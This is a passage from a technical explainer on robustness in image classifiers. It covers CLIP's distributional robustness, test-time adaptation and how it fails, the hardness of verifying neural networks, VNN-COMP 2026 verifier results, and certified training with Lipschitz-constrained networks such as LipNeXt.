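Objects tend to look smaller in testing than in training, because training usually crops and enlarges random parts of each image while testing uses a fixed central crop. Testing at a higher resolution partly corrects this, and a short round of fine-tuning with the test-time cropping often helps further. Both made a substantial difference on ImageNet-A and ObjectNet. They did little for ImageNet-C, whose images are stored at 224 × 224 pixels and contain no further detail to recover. The reported results use the best of eight resolutions, chosen using the test results, so a user who has to choose in advance should expect smaller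 gains.

Pre-training on more pictures helps little if they are unlike the test pictures. In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, pre-training on the larger ImageNet lowered a ResNet-50's error on ImageNet-R only from 63.9% to 62.8%. Pre-training on about a billion Instagram pictures, where drawings and other renditions are more common, lowered a larger CNN's error from 57.5% to 24.2%.

### Why is CLIP robust?

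OpenAI's CLIP, released in 2021, was trained on 400 million images and their captions. It has an image network, either a CNN or a transformer, and a text network. The two are trained together with a contrastive loss, which falls as an image's output gets closer to that of its own caption and further from those of other captions. To classify an image, a user writes a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and picks the class whose caption output is closest to the image's.

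CLIP's accuracy drops by about 6 points from ImageNet to ImageNetV2, half the usual loss. It was among the first models with large effective robustness on several natural shifts at once, and many people suspected that language was the reason. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested that and several other explanations in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*.

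Earlier work gave reason to set aside two possible explanations for CLIP's effective robustness. CLIP's developers had found that architecture and model size didn't affect it. The number of training images alone couldn't explain it either, because training on a random fraction of a dataset leaves a model on the same line relating accuracy on the original test set to accuracy under distribution shift.

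To test the effect of language, the researchers recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet training images. They trained one ResNet-50 on the images with this text, as in CLIP, and another on the same images with ordinary class labels. On most of the shifted test sets, both models fell on roughly the same line, well below OpenAI's CLIP. Starting from OpenAI's trained text network raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

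The reverse experiment kept the varied images and removed nearly all the language. It used 15 million captioned Flickr pictures from a collection called YFCC, on which CLIP-style training does produce effective robustness:

1. Train a vision transformer on the pictures alone, by teaching it to match differently altered copies of the same picture.
2. Search the captions for ImageNet class names, and keep the 1.7 million pictures whose caption names exactly one class.
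3. Fine-tune the network on those pictures as an ordinary classifier, without a text network.

This network reached 35.7% accuracy on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted test sets. CLIP trained on the same collection reached 37.9% and 19.9%, so their effective robustness was similar. Changing the wording of the captions used at test time didn't explain CLIP's robustness, and neither did contrastive training on ImageNet images alone.

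Fang and colleagues concluded that the training images are the main cause, and that captions help indirectly by making varied images easy to collect without labelling. The evidence against language supervision as the cause is strong for the datasets they tested, though their networks were far less accurate than the best CLIP models. The evidence that variety is the relevant property of the images is weaker, because YFCC and ImageNet differ in many other ways. *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) still treated the cause as an open question.

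Fine-tuning can undo some of the benefit. Fang and colleagues cite earlier work in which effective robustness fell almost steadily during fine-tuning, so a user who adapts such a model to a narrow task should then retest it on shifted images.

### How much of this is overlap with the test sets?

A web-scale training set can overlap with a test set by containing copies of the test images or other images of the same kind. Copies seem to matter little. Alec Radford and colleagues, who developed CLIP, searched its training data for near-duplicates of images in 35 test sets. The median overlap was 2.2%, and removing the duplicates rarely changed accuracy by more than 0.1 percentage points.

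Training images of the same kind as the test images matter more. The searches described earlier found pictures in LAION that closely resemble ImageNet-C's corrupted images. In 2023 Prasanna Mayilvahanan and colleagues tested the effect of such similarity by removing images from LAION until the rest were no closer to the test sets than ImageNet's training images are. CLIP models trained on the remaining images did worse on some shifted test sets, but their overall accuracy stayed high. Close resemblance to individual test images therefore can't fully explain CLIP's robustness.

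In its next experiment, in 2024, the same group trained CLIP models only on the natural photographs in LAION, filtering out drawings, paintings and other renditions. These models were considerably less accurate on renditions than models trained on a mixture, and the researchers concluded that a significant part of CLIP's apparent generalisation comes from having trained on the test style. This is consistent with their earlier result, because deleting only the sketches closest to the test images leaves plenty of other sketches to learn from.

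As with ImageNet-C, a web-trained network's good score on sketches is weak evidence that it will do well on images that are rare on the web, such as those from a new medical scanner.

### Recomputing the normalisation statistics

Augmentation and pre-training happen before anyone knows what the new images look like. A network can also adapt once they arrive, even without labels. The simplest method uses batch normalisation, which usually relies on averages saved from the training images.

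Suppose a channel had a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 in training. Normalisation then turns values of 3 and 1 into +1 and −1, and a ReLU passes only the first. If fog changes every value v in this channel to 0.5v + 3, the two values become 4.5 and 3.5, and normalising them with the saved training statistics gives 2.5 and 1.5. Both now pass the ReLU, so later layers also receive a signal from the second value, which would have been set to zero without fog.

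On the foggy images, the channel has a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Using these numbers instead gives (4.5 − 4)/0.5 = +1 and (3.5 − 4)/0.5 = −1, as before. Recomputing the statistics can therefore undo any change that shifts and scales a whole channel, but it can't restore detail that the corruption has destroyed.

In 2020 Steffen Schneider and colleagues used this adaptation to lower a ResNet-50's mCE on ImageNet-C from 76.7 to 62.2 without changing its weights, a larger gain than AugMix gave. It also lowered the mCE of a network already trained with DeepAugment and AugMix from 53.6 to 45.4. The test conditions were favourable, because the network adapted to each corruption separately and had many images for estimating the statistics.

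### Minimising entropy

Entropy measures how undecided a prediction is:

H = −Σ p log p

A prediction with class probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 has an entropy of 0.90, while a more confident one with probabilities of 0.9, 0.08 and 0.02 has an entropy of 0.38. Confident predictions are right more often, so lowering the entropy on new images might also make the network more accurate.

Dequan Wang, Evan Shelhamer and colleagues built a method called Tent on this idea in 2020. For each batch of test images, Tent recomputes the normalisation statistics, calculates the average entropy, and takes one gradient step to lower it, changing only the scales and offsets in the normalisation layers. Mummadi and colleagues' experiment with labelled corrupted images showed how much adjusting these few parameters can help, and Tent adjusts them without labels. A ResNet-50's average error on ImageNet-C was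 about 60% without adaptation, 50% with new statistics alone and 44% with Tent.

### When adaptation makes things worse

Both methods assume that a batch of test images is large, comes from one kind of shift and contains a normal mixture of classes. The same arithmetic shows what happens when any of these assumptions fails.

In a batch of one image, every channel has a mean of zero after normalisation, whatever the picture shows. If a channel detects feathers, the network can no longer tell how strongly it responded overall. Schneider and colleagues reduced this problem by blending the saved statistics with the new ones:

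mean used = (N · saved mean + n · batch mean) / (N + n)

where n is the number of test images and N sets how much the saved statistics count. With N = 16, a single image contributes about 6% of the mean, while 64 images contribute 80%. With a suitable N, even one image gave a small improvement.

When a batch mixes images with different shifts, its statistics suit none of them. If half the batch is foggy and half is clear, the channel from the fog example has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of about 1.27. Normalization then maps a clear image's value of 3 to 0 instead of +1, and a foggy image's value of 3.5 to +0.4 instead of −1. For the clear images, adaptation is worse than no adaptation.

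A change in class balance can erase the signal that identifies a class. Suppose the feather channel gives 5 for birds and 0 for everything else. After normalisation, a bird's value becomes +3 in a batch with 10% birds and +0.33 in a batch with 90% birds. In a batch of only birds it becomes 0, the value of an average image. A wildlife camera beside a nest could easily produce such a batch.

Entropy minimisation has these problems too, and a network can also reach the lowest possible entropy, zero, by labelling every image "bottle" with complete confidence. In 2023 Shuaicheng Niu and colleagues found that Tent and similar methods could fail to help, or do harm, in all three situations, and that networks sometimes collapsed to a single label. Skipping test images that produced large, unreliable gradients made adaptation more stable.

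They also found that networks with group or layer normalisation, which compute their statistics within each image, were more stable than those with batch normalisation, though they could still collapse. ConvNeXt uses layer normalisation, so it has no saved statistics for the simpler method to recompute, but entropy minimisation can still adjust its scales and offsets.

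## Why is it hard to prove that a CNN is robust?

A proof of robustness has to cover every allowed change to an image, and no known method does this quickly for every network. Software can now prove some claims about CNNs as large as VGG-16, but it still runs out of time on many images, even for far smaller networks. For changes such as fog or a new camera, it is often unclear exactly what to prove.

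### The claim at one image

Let z_y and z_j be a network's scores for the correct class y and another class j. The network is robust at an image x if

z_y(x + δ) − z_j(x + δ) > 0 for every other class j and every δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

The difference on the left is the margin over class j, so the claim is that the smallest margin within the budget is positive. Proving this requires a lower bound on that smallest margin, but an attack can give only an upper bound.

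On CIFAR-10, a perturbation budget of 2/255 allows up to five whole-number settings for each of an image's 3,072 values. That makes up to about 10^2147 possible images, far too many to test. A verifier is a program that tries to settle whether the network is robust without testing every image. Brau and colleagues call a verifier complete if it produces a counterexample whenever the claim of robustness is false. An incomplete verifier may answer "unknown".

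An ordinarily trained CNN is hardly ever robust at the usual perturbation budgets, so there is rarely any robustness to prove. Once a network is in use, nobody supplies the correct label y, so a proof can show only that the network's answer is stable. Brau and colleagues point out that a confidently wrong answer can also be stable.

### A logic puzzle inside a network

ReLUs make robustness hard to prove. If a verifier knew whether each ReLU's input was positive or negative, the network would be one linear function, and standard linear programming would find the smallest margin. But n ReLUs have up to 2ⁿ combinations of states. The aircraft collision-avoidance networks in *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) each had 300 ReLUs, which allows up to about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations.

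Katz and colleagues showed that there is probably no fast verification method that works for every network, by building a 3-SAT problem into a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the problem is to make every clause true by setting each variable to true or false. 3-SAT is NP-complete, which means a proposed solution is quick to check, and a fast method of finding solutions would also give a fast method for every other problem whose solutions are quick to check. Nobody has found such a method, and most computer scientists think none exists.

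In a slightly simplified version of the construction, each variable is a pixel value, with 0 for false and 1 for true. "Not c" becomes 1 − c, and the clause "a or b or not c" becomes

1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − (1 − c)) = 1 − ReLU(c − a − b)

This equals 0 when a and b are false and c is true, which is the only combination that makes the clause false, and it equals 1 otherwise.

Pixels can also take values such as 0.5, which is neither true nor false. To exclude such values, the network computes a penalty for each pixel, x − ReLU(2x − 1), which is 0 at x = 0 and x = 1 and positive in between. Let s be the sum of the clause values minus the sum of the penalties. With m clauses, s can reach m only if every pixel is 0 or 1 and every clause is true.

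Now suppose the network outputs "cat" when s reaches m and "dog" otherwise. It outputs "dog" for a grey image with every pixel at 0.5. A budget of 0.5 lets each pixel take any value from 0 to 1, so a perturbation can change the output to "cat" exactly when the formula has a solution. A fast method for deciding robustness for every network would therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly. This also applies to CNNs, because a convolution whose filter covers the whole image is a fully connected layer.

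(Katz and colleagues used a different expression to exclude in-between values. As printed, it also accepts 0.5, but the penalty above avoids the problem and the result stands.)

The result also explains why attacking a network is easier than proving it robust. One pass through the network is enough to confirm that a perturbation is harmful, but nobody knows of equally short evidence of robustness that would work for every robust network.

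NP-completeness describes the worst case, and real networks may be much easier to verify. Even networks built from logic puzzles can be manageable when they are small. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe such a test in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, their report on a yearly contest between verifiers. Its 100 networks encoded random 3-SAT formulas with 2 to 100 variables. Half of the formulas were solvable, and four verifiers got all 100 right.

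### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

NP-completeness doesn't determine how slow verification has to be. To estimate that, theorists often relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the time needed to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables. The construction above uses one pixel per variable, so the hypothesis implied that worst-case verification time grows exponentially with the number of pixels.

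The hypothesis is false. OpenAI announced a refutation in October 2026, as Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) reported on their computational complexity blog. Aaronson (2026) gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm as roughly exp(n/√log n) for n variables, which grows more slowly than any true exponential. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents another such algorithm, with a computer-checked proof.

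Lower bounds on verification time that assumed the hypothesis have therefore lost their support. The NP-completeness result never used it and is unaffected.

This hasn't made verifiers any faster. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated that OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility unless the formula has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer can store. Translating a verification problem into 3-SAT can also add many variables, which could cancel out such a small saving even in theory.

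### Bounding every image at once

Practical verifiers work with ranges instead of individual images. The simplest method, interval bounds, starts with the range of each pixel and calculates a range for every value in the network, layer by layer. The true values always lie inside these ranges, but the ranges can be much too wide.

For x between −1 and 1, each term of f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) lies between 0 and 1, so the interval bound on f is 2. The true maximum is 1, because the two terms can't both be positive. The interval bound is too high because it is calculated as if the terms varied independently, when both depend on the same x. Splitting on the sign of x fixes this, since one of the terms is then 0 in each case and the bound falls to 1.

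In a deep network, the overestimate grows with each layer. Suppose each value in a layer is a sum of 100 inputs with weights of +0.1 or −0.1. If each input can vary by ±r, the calculated range for the output is ±10r. After three such layers it can be ±1,000r, although for any actual image most of the changes in the inputs would cancel out.

Linear bound propagation keeps track of how values depend on each other. It encloses each ReLU between two straight lines. If the input v of a ReLU lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, then

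αv ≤ ReLU(v) ≤ u(v − l)/(u − l)

for any slope α from 0 to 1. In the example, this gives ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) ≤ (1 − x)/2. Adding the two cancels x and leaves exactly 1, with no need to split.

For a whole network, the verifier starts with the margin and works backwards. It replaces each ReLU in the last hidden layer with whichever line gives a safe lower bound, then does the same for the layer before, until only pixels remain. The result is a linear function with one coefficient aᵢ per pixel value and a constant b, and the margin can't fall below it. Its smallest value within the budget is easy to calculate:

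Σ aᵢxᵢ + b − ε Σ |aᵢ|

If this is positive for every wrong class, the network is robust at x.

The choice of α affects how tight the bounds are. For the lower bound on f, slopes of 1 and 0 give f ≥ x, which allows values down to −1, while equal slopes give f ≥ 0, which is exact. According to Ladner and colleagues, α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won in 2026, adjusts these slopes by gradient ascent to make the bounds as tight as it can.

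### Branch-and-bound

Even the best lines can leave a gap. Let g(x) = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.5), again with x between −1 and 1. It rises from 0 at x = 0 to 0.5 at x = 0.5, then falls back to 0. Suppose the claim is that g stays below 0.6. The interval bound is 1. The linear bound is

g ≤ (x + 1)/2 − 2α(x − 0.5)

which is lowest at α = 1/4, where it equals 0.75. The claim is true, but neither bound proves it.

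Splitting on the sign of x does. If x is at least 0, ReLU(x) is x, and the linear bound with α = 1/2 is 0.5. If x is at most 0, both ReLUs output 0 and so does g.

Branch-and-bound automates this:

1. Calculate bounds for the whole set of allowed images. If they prove the claim, stop.
2. Otherwise pick a ReLU whose input could still be positive or negative, and create one case for each sign.
3. Recalculate the bounds in each case with the sign as an extra condition, and drop the cases that are now proved.
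4. Keep splitting the rest until none are left, a counterexample turns up, or time runs out.

With k undecided ReLUs there may be 2ᵏ cases, so 40 undecided ReLUs could mean about a trillion cases. Tight bounds reduce the number by settling many cases early. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes an addition to α,β-CROWN that also discards parts of a case it has already proved. This cut the total running time by more than half on one family of control problems.

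### Parameters, undecided ReLUs and inputs

The number of parameters mainly affects how long each calculation of the bounds takes, and doesn't by itself make a proof hard. For example, the formula above would give the exact smallest margin even for a linear classifier with a billion weights.

The number of undecided ReLUs determines how many cases there may be. It depends on the budget as well as the network, since at a tiny budget nearly every ReLU keeps the same sign for all the allowed images. A network can also have more undecided ReLUs without computing anything different. If v always lies between 2 and 4, then ReLU(v) is simply v and there is nothing to decide. But v also equals

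3 + ReLU(v − 3) − ReLU(3 − v)

and both of these ReLUs are undecided. One of the competition's benchmarks uses this general idea. Its software, ReluSplitter, rewrites a network so that it gives the same outputs but is harder to verify.

Verification gets harder with more inputs, partly because more pixels can lower the margin together. The sum Σ|aᵢ| in the formula represents this combined effect. With few inputs, a verifier can also split the input ranges instead of the ReLUs. Halving the range of each of five inputs gives 32 pieces, but halving each of the 3,072 input ranges of a CIFAR-10 image gives 2^3072 pieces.

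Some results for α,β-CROWN in 2026, where "settled" means proved or refuted:

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs that can vary | Claims settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 32 of 32 |
| Generators of road scenes | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 20 of 21 |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 18 of 18 |
| ResNet for TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 177 of 200 |
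| ResNets for CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |

Every claim about the largest network, VGG-16, was settled, while the smallest ResNets had the most claims left unsettled, so parameter count is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. But the benchmarks weren't equally difficult. The organisers of the two ResNet benchmarks had removed images that simple linear bounds could handle, and they allowed 100 seconds per claim. The limit for VGG-16 averaged 20 minutes.

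### What verifiers can do in 2026

α,β-CROWN proved all 18 VGG-16 claims, which cover changes ranging from a single pixel to all 150,528 input values. The runner-up proved 16, and two others proved 15 each. But Ladner and colleagues don't state the perturbation budgets, and 18 claims are far too few to estimate certified accuracy. The result shows that verifiers can process a network of this size, but not that VGG-16 is robust at 4/255.

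A better picture comes from six CNNs that Konstantin Kaulen contributed to the competition. Their training rewarded provable robustness as well as accuracy. Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network, with up to 1,000 seconds for each. CNN-7 is the standard seven-layer design, and the wide version has more channels. All figures are percentages:

| Dataset and budget | Network | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timed out |
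|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54 | 66.04 | 6.58 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37 | 60.28 | 14.33 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19 | 35.49 | 1.34 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74 | 34.60 | 1.32 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21 | 27.81 | 2.36 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89 | 28.35 | 4.01 |

At a perturbation size of 2/255, widening the CIFAR-10 network raised clean accuracy by 1.8 points but lowered certified accuracy by 5.8. The drop doesn't show that the wide network is less robust, because certified accuracy counts timeouts as failures and timeouts rose by 7.8 points. If the networks were robust on every image that timed out, robust accuracy would be 74.6% for the wide network and 72.6% for the narrower one. So the wide network may well be more robust, but nobody can currently show it. Its 1,433 timeouts add up to almost 17 days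 of computing.

Widening didn't have this effect everywhere. At 8/255 it hardly changed the number of timeouts, and on TinyImageNet certified accuracy rose slightly even though timeouts also rose. Timeouts may be rare at 8/255 because training for a larger perturbation budget leaves fewer undecided ReLUs, but those networks misclassify more than 40% of clean images.

For the competition, Kaulen picked 60 claims about these networks, deliberately including many that were slow to check. α,β-CROWN settled 38 of them, proving 27 and finding counterexamples to 11. A basic verifier that ran an attack and then computed linear bounds, without splitting, also found 11 counterexamples but proved none of the claims. On a benchmark of malware classifiers, the same verifier settled 149 of 150 claims, so how much splitting helps depends heavily on the network.

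### Can the verifiers be wrong?

A verifier's proof can be wrong because it is the output of a large program that usually works with rounded numbers. In the 2026 competition, eight of the 13 verifiers gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect. Some of these answers were faulty counterexamples rather than false proofs. One verifier had 955 incorrect answers, which its developer attributes at least partly to a late bug in how it wrote out counterexamples. α,β-CROWN had one incorrect answer, in a benchmark with counterexamples planted where attacks have trouble finding them.

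Vibecheck, which came second overall, had none. Its developers made it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding agent. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check, so that users wouldn't have to trust the verifier.

### Do robust networks have to be large?

The result at 2/255 suggests keeping networks small, but there is a theoretical reason to make them large. In 2021 Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke proved what they called a universal law of robustness. It concerns a model with p parameters that fits n training examples with d input values each. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the model's Lipschitz constant L must be at least

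L ≥ √(nd/p)

About n parameters can be enough to fit n examples, but fitting them smoothly, with a small Lipschitz constant L, takes about nd parameters, where d is the input dimension.

The proof uses the fact that when inputs have many dimensions d, a smooth function gives almost the same output for nearly all random inputs. The chance that one particular function with Lipschitz constant L matches n noisy labels is therefore tiny, roughly e^(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters can represent roughly eᵖ noticeably different functions, so p must be at least about nd/L² for one of them to have a reasonable chance of fitting the labels.

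For CIFAR-10, nd is 50,000 × 3,072, or about 154 million. WRN-28-10 has 36.5 million parameters, so the formula gives an L of at least about 2. Lowering that bound to 1 would take about four times as many parameters. This calculation leaves out the constants, so it only illustrates how the bound scales.

The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- The labels contain some noise, and the model fits them more closely than it could without memorising that noise. A network that stops training earlier may escape the bound.
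- The inputs come from a distribution such as a Gaussian, or a mixture of similar ones, in which smooth functions are nearly constant. Photographs may not behave like this, and they probably vary in far fewer than d independent ways.
- The parameters have a limited size, and the model's output changes smoothly with them.

Even where these conditions hold, the theorem shows only that a small model can't be smooth. It doesn't guarantee that a large one will be, or provide a way to train it. L also measures the function's steepest slope over all possible inputs, so a network could have a large L because it is steep far from any photograph and still be robust near all of them.

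The theorem is consistent with the difficulty of verifying wide networks, because it is about parameters and verifiers have trouble mostly with undecided ReLUs. A large network whose ReLU inputs rarely change sign near real images could be both smooth and easy to verify, and some training methods aim for this.

### Why fog is harder to specify than an l∞ budget

An l∞ budget translates directly into two inequalities per pixel value, but "this dog, in fog" has no such translation. ImageNet-C's fog program defines a precise set of images, but a proof about them would cover only that program's fog. Thick enough fog also hides the dog completely, so at some point "dog" stops being the right label, and people have to judge where that point is.

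Robustness to X-rays from a new hospital is even harder to prove, because there may be no original X-ray to compare with the new one. The claim is about a whole population of images, but researchers only have samples, which can't prove that it holds for every image. Researchers therefore have no agreed formal definition of natural shift that a verifier could use, only definitions for particular cases.

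The MetaRoom benchmark uses detailed 3D scans of rooms to calculate how much each pixel can change when a camera moves or turns slightly. A verifier then checks every image within those pixel ranges, including many that no camera movement would produce. The verifier α,β-CROWN settled 99 of 100 claims, proving 93 of them. But the camera movements were tiny, such as a hundredth of a millimetre forwards or backwards.

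For changes without a convenient formula, researchers can train a generator G that takes an image x and a short list of numbers z and produces an altered version of x. The claim becomes

f(G(x, z)) = y for every z within distance r of z₀

where z₀ stands for a typical change. Generator and classifier together form one network, so ordinary verifiers can work on it. There are also far fewer inputs that can vary. Robey (2024) develops this approach in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, a doctoral thesis that uses learned models of natural variation in training and also covers proofs about real-world shifts.

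The 2026 competition included a small example that used MNIST digits and a generator trained to slant them. Six verifiers settled all 72 claims, proving 64 and refuting eight.

Such a proof covers every image that the generator can produce from the allowed z. If real slanted handwriting looks different from the generator's version, the proof doesn't apply to it. If the generator produces images that would never occur in reality, the verifier may reject a classifier that would have worked well. We can only check how well the generator matches reality by comparing its output with real images, which again means relying on samples.

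## Which networks can be given a guarantee, and how strong is it?

Researchers can guarantee the robustness of small CNNs trained to be easy to verify, networks whose layers can't magnify a change, and almost any network that still works on very noisy images. The guarantees hold for small changes and usually come with a large drop in accuracy on clean images. On ImageNet, a deterministic guarantee against l2 changes of length 1 covers about 22% of images, and a statistical one covers just over half.

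### Training on a bound

Certified training makes a network easier to verify by putting interval bounds into the loss. For each training image, the algorithm:

1. calculates interval bounds on the class scores
2. subtracts the highest possible score of each wrong class from the lowest possible score of the correct one, which gives a lower bound on each margin
3. computes the cross-entropy loss as if these bounds were the actual margins
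4. adjusts the weights to reduce that loss.

With two classes, a margin of m gives a loss of ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ). Suppose the margin is 3 on the clean image, PGD lowers it to 1, and the interval bound is −2. The losses are then 0.05, 0.31 and 2.13, and the true worst-case loss lies between 0.31 and 2.13. Adversarial training minimises the PGD loss of 0.31, although PGD may miss more harmful changes, while certified training minimises the upper bound of 2.13. The image is proved robust once the lower bound on every margin is positive.

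This loss also penalizes the network for errors in the bound. In a two-layer example from *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2023), a score difference that must stay below zero has a true maximum of −0.3 but an interval bound of 0.6. To get a low loss, the network has to shrink its weights or avoid relying on changes that cancel out, which rules out many ways of combining features that would help on clean images.

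Training on linear bounds has consistently given worse networks than training on looser bounds. One explanation is that linear bounds make the loss discontinuous and harder to minimise.

Mixing in an adversarial loss works better:

loss = α · interval loss + (1 − α) · adversarial loss

With α = 0.1, the example above has a loss of 0.49. *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (2023) proposed several such mixtures, including one that averages the margins before computing the loss. A mixture is no longer an upper bound on the worst-case loss, so a low value does not guarantee robustness, and a verifier has to check the trained network.

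Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, replaced the adversarial part with a teacher. The teacher is an adversarially trained CNN with the same seven-layer design. The student learns to give attacked images the class probabilities that the teacher gives the clean ones, while the interval loss keeps its bounds tight. Accuracy, in per cent:

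| Dataset and l∞ budget | Network | Clean | AutoAttack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Teacher | 88.7 | 72.4 | about 0 |
| | Student | 79.2 | 68.4 | 65.1 |
| | Interval loss only | 67.5 | – | 56.0 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Teacher | 73.6 | 42.0 | about 0 |
| | Student | 53.7 | 36.7 | 35.8 |
| | Interval loss only | 48.5 | – | 35.3 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Teacher | 46.8 | 33.2 | about 0 |
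| | Student | 40.1 | 31.1 | 28.2 |
| | Interval loss only | 26.8 | – | 19.8 |

The "about 0" means that the verifier couldn't prove any of the first ten images robust within 1,000 seconds each. For the student at 8/255, the attack and the proofs narrow robust accuracy to a range of less than one percentage point. But the student's clean accuracy is 20 points below the teacher's. The weight α controls this trade-off. As Melis and colleagues lowered α on TinyImageNet, clean accuracy and accuracy under attack rose, while certified accuracy rose at first and then collapsed.

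### How much of the progress is tuning?

Part of the apparent progress in certified training comes from how researchers tune the methods. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, retuned four methods with the same search procedure and compared them across a range of trade-offs between clean and certified accuracy. At 2/255, an older method that combines interval and linear bounds gained almost 6 points of clean accuracy over its best published results. At 8/255, the newest methods were only marginally better than plain interval training, which agrees with the half-point difference in certified accuracy in the table.

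They also found that researchers commonly use the test images to choose settings. When they used separate validation images instead, every method did worse on CIFAR-10, so published certified accuracies are probably somewhat too high.

Searching for the last few proofs takes most of the computing time. For one method at 2/255, lowering the time limit per image from 1,000 seconds to 100 reduced verification time from 1,311 hours to 208 and did not change the conclusions about which settings were best.

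Interval methods have other limits. *Position* (2025) points out that until very recently they worked with only a few kinds of architecture. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, none of the ReLU networks matches SortNet, which reaches 54.8% clean and 40.4% certified accuracy. SortNet's guarantee comes from its architecture, which ensures that the output can't change more than the input, measured in the l∞ norm.

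### From a margin to a radius

Most networks of that kind limit changes in the l2 norm. Let F(x) be the list of class scores, and suppose F has Lipschitz constant L, so that

‖F(x + δ) − F(x)‖₂ ≤ L‖δ‖₂

Let M be the margin, the top score minus the runner-up. To change the answer, the scores have to move until the two are level. The shortest way is to lower the top score by M/2 and raise the runner-up by M/2, which moves the list by

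√( (M/2)² + (M/2)² ) = M/√2

A change to the image moves the scores by at most L‖δ‖₂, so the answer can't change while

‖δ‖₂ < M / (L√2)

With a margin of 0.8 and L = 1, the certified radius is 0.8/1.414, or about 0.57. The calculation uses only the class scores, so it adds almost no computation to classifying the image.

A large margin guarantees little robustness unless the Lipschitz constant L is small. In an example from Brau and colleagues, a ResNet-56 had a margin of 10.2 on a CIFAR-10 image, but an l2 change of about 0.07 reduced the margin to zero. A network with L = 1 had a certified radius of 0.24 on the same image.

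An ordinary CNN has a Lipschitz constant, but finding it exactly is NP-hard even for shallow ReLU networks, as ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin (2025) note in *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks*. Multiplying the layers' constants gives a quick upper bound, but it is usually far too high. A linear layer's constant is its largest singular value, the most it can stretch any input. Suppose one layer doubles u and halves v, and the next halves u and doubles v. Each has a constant of 2, so the product is 4, but together they leave the input unchanged, so the true constant is 1. With ten such pairs, the product is about a million, and the radius of 0.57 shrinks to less than a millionth. Semidefinite programming, a kind of optimisation over matrices, gives tighter bounds by analysing the layers together. The computation it needs grows with the cube of the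 number of activation functions, which makes the standard version impractical for large CNNs.

### Convolutions that preserve length

The solution is to build a network in which the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is small from the start. An orthogonal matrix preserves the length of every vector, so all its singular values are 1. The Lipschitz constants of orthogonal layers therefore multiply to 1, however many layers there are.

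*LipSSD* (2026), which describes an object detector built from such layers, keeps all the singular values close to 1. Capping only the largest at 1 would also give a valid certificate, but the smaller ones would then shrink parts of the signal and of the training gradient at every layer.

For a convolution, one method starts by writing the filters as a matrix W with one row per output channel. It scales the matrix down so that no singular value exceeds 1, then repeats

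W ← W( I + ½(I − WᵀW) )

Each step changes a singular value s into 1.5s − 0.5s³. A value of 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, 0.98 and almost exactly 1. Neighbouring patches of the image overlap, so the layer also needs a final scaling to keep its constant at 1.

Another method uses the Fourier transform, which turns a convolution with wrap-around edges into a separate small matrix for each spatial frequency. Making each of these matrices orthogonal makes the whole convolution preserve length. This method requires a Fourier transform and its inverse in every layer. *Orthogonium* (2026) describes a software library that works directly on the filters and supports strides and grouped channels, and reports a slowdown of about 10% on ImageNet compared with ordinary convolutions.

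ReLU never magnifies a change, but it shrinks the signal by deleting negative values. Many of these networks instead sort the values in pairs, which preserves the signal's length. Training must also produce large margins, because otherwise a network with L = 1 gives valid but tiny radii. Certifying a radius of 1, for example, requires a margin above 1.41, so the loss penalises smaller margins even when the prediction is correct.

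### LipNeXt and ImageNet

Until recently, most networks of this kind had at most a few hundred million parameters and did poorly on ImageNet. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) scaled one up to two billion parameters. They keep each weight matrix close to orthogonal by multiplying it at each training step by a nearly orthogonal matrix. Small errors build up over these steps, so after every pass through the data they replace each weight matrix with the nearest orthogonal one.

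They trained separate networks for two l2 radii. Accuracy on ImageNet, in per cent:

| Network | Parameters | Radius | Clean | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | 1 | 18.8 | 14.2 |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | 1 | 40.2 | 21.1 |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 1 | 41.0 | 22.4 |
| BRONet, with generated images | 86 million | 36/255 | 52.3 | 40.7 |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | 36/255 | 55.9 | 40.3 |
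| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 36/255 | 57.0 | 41.2 |

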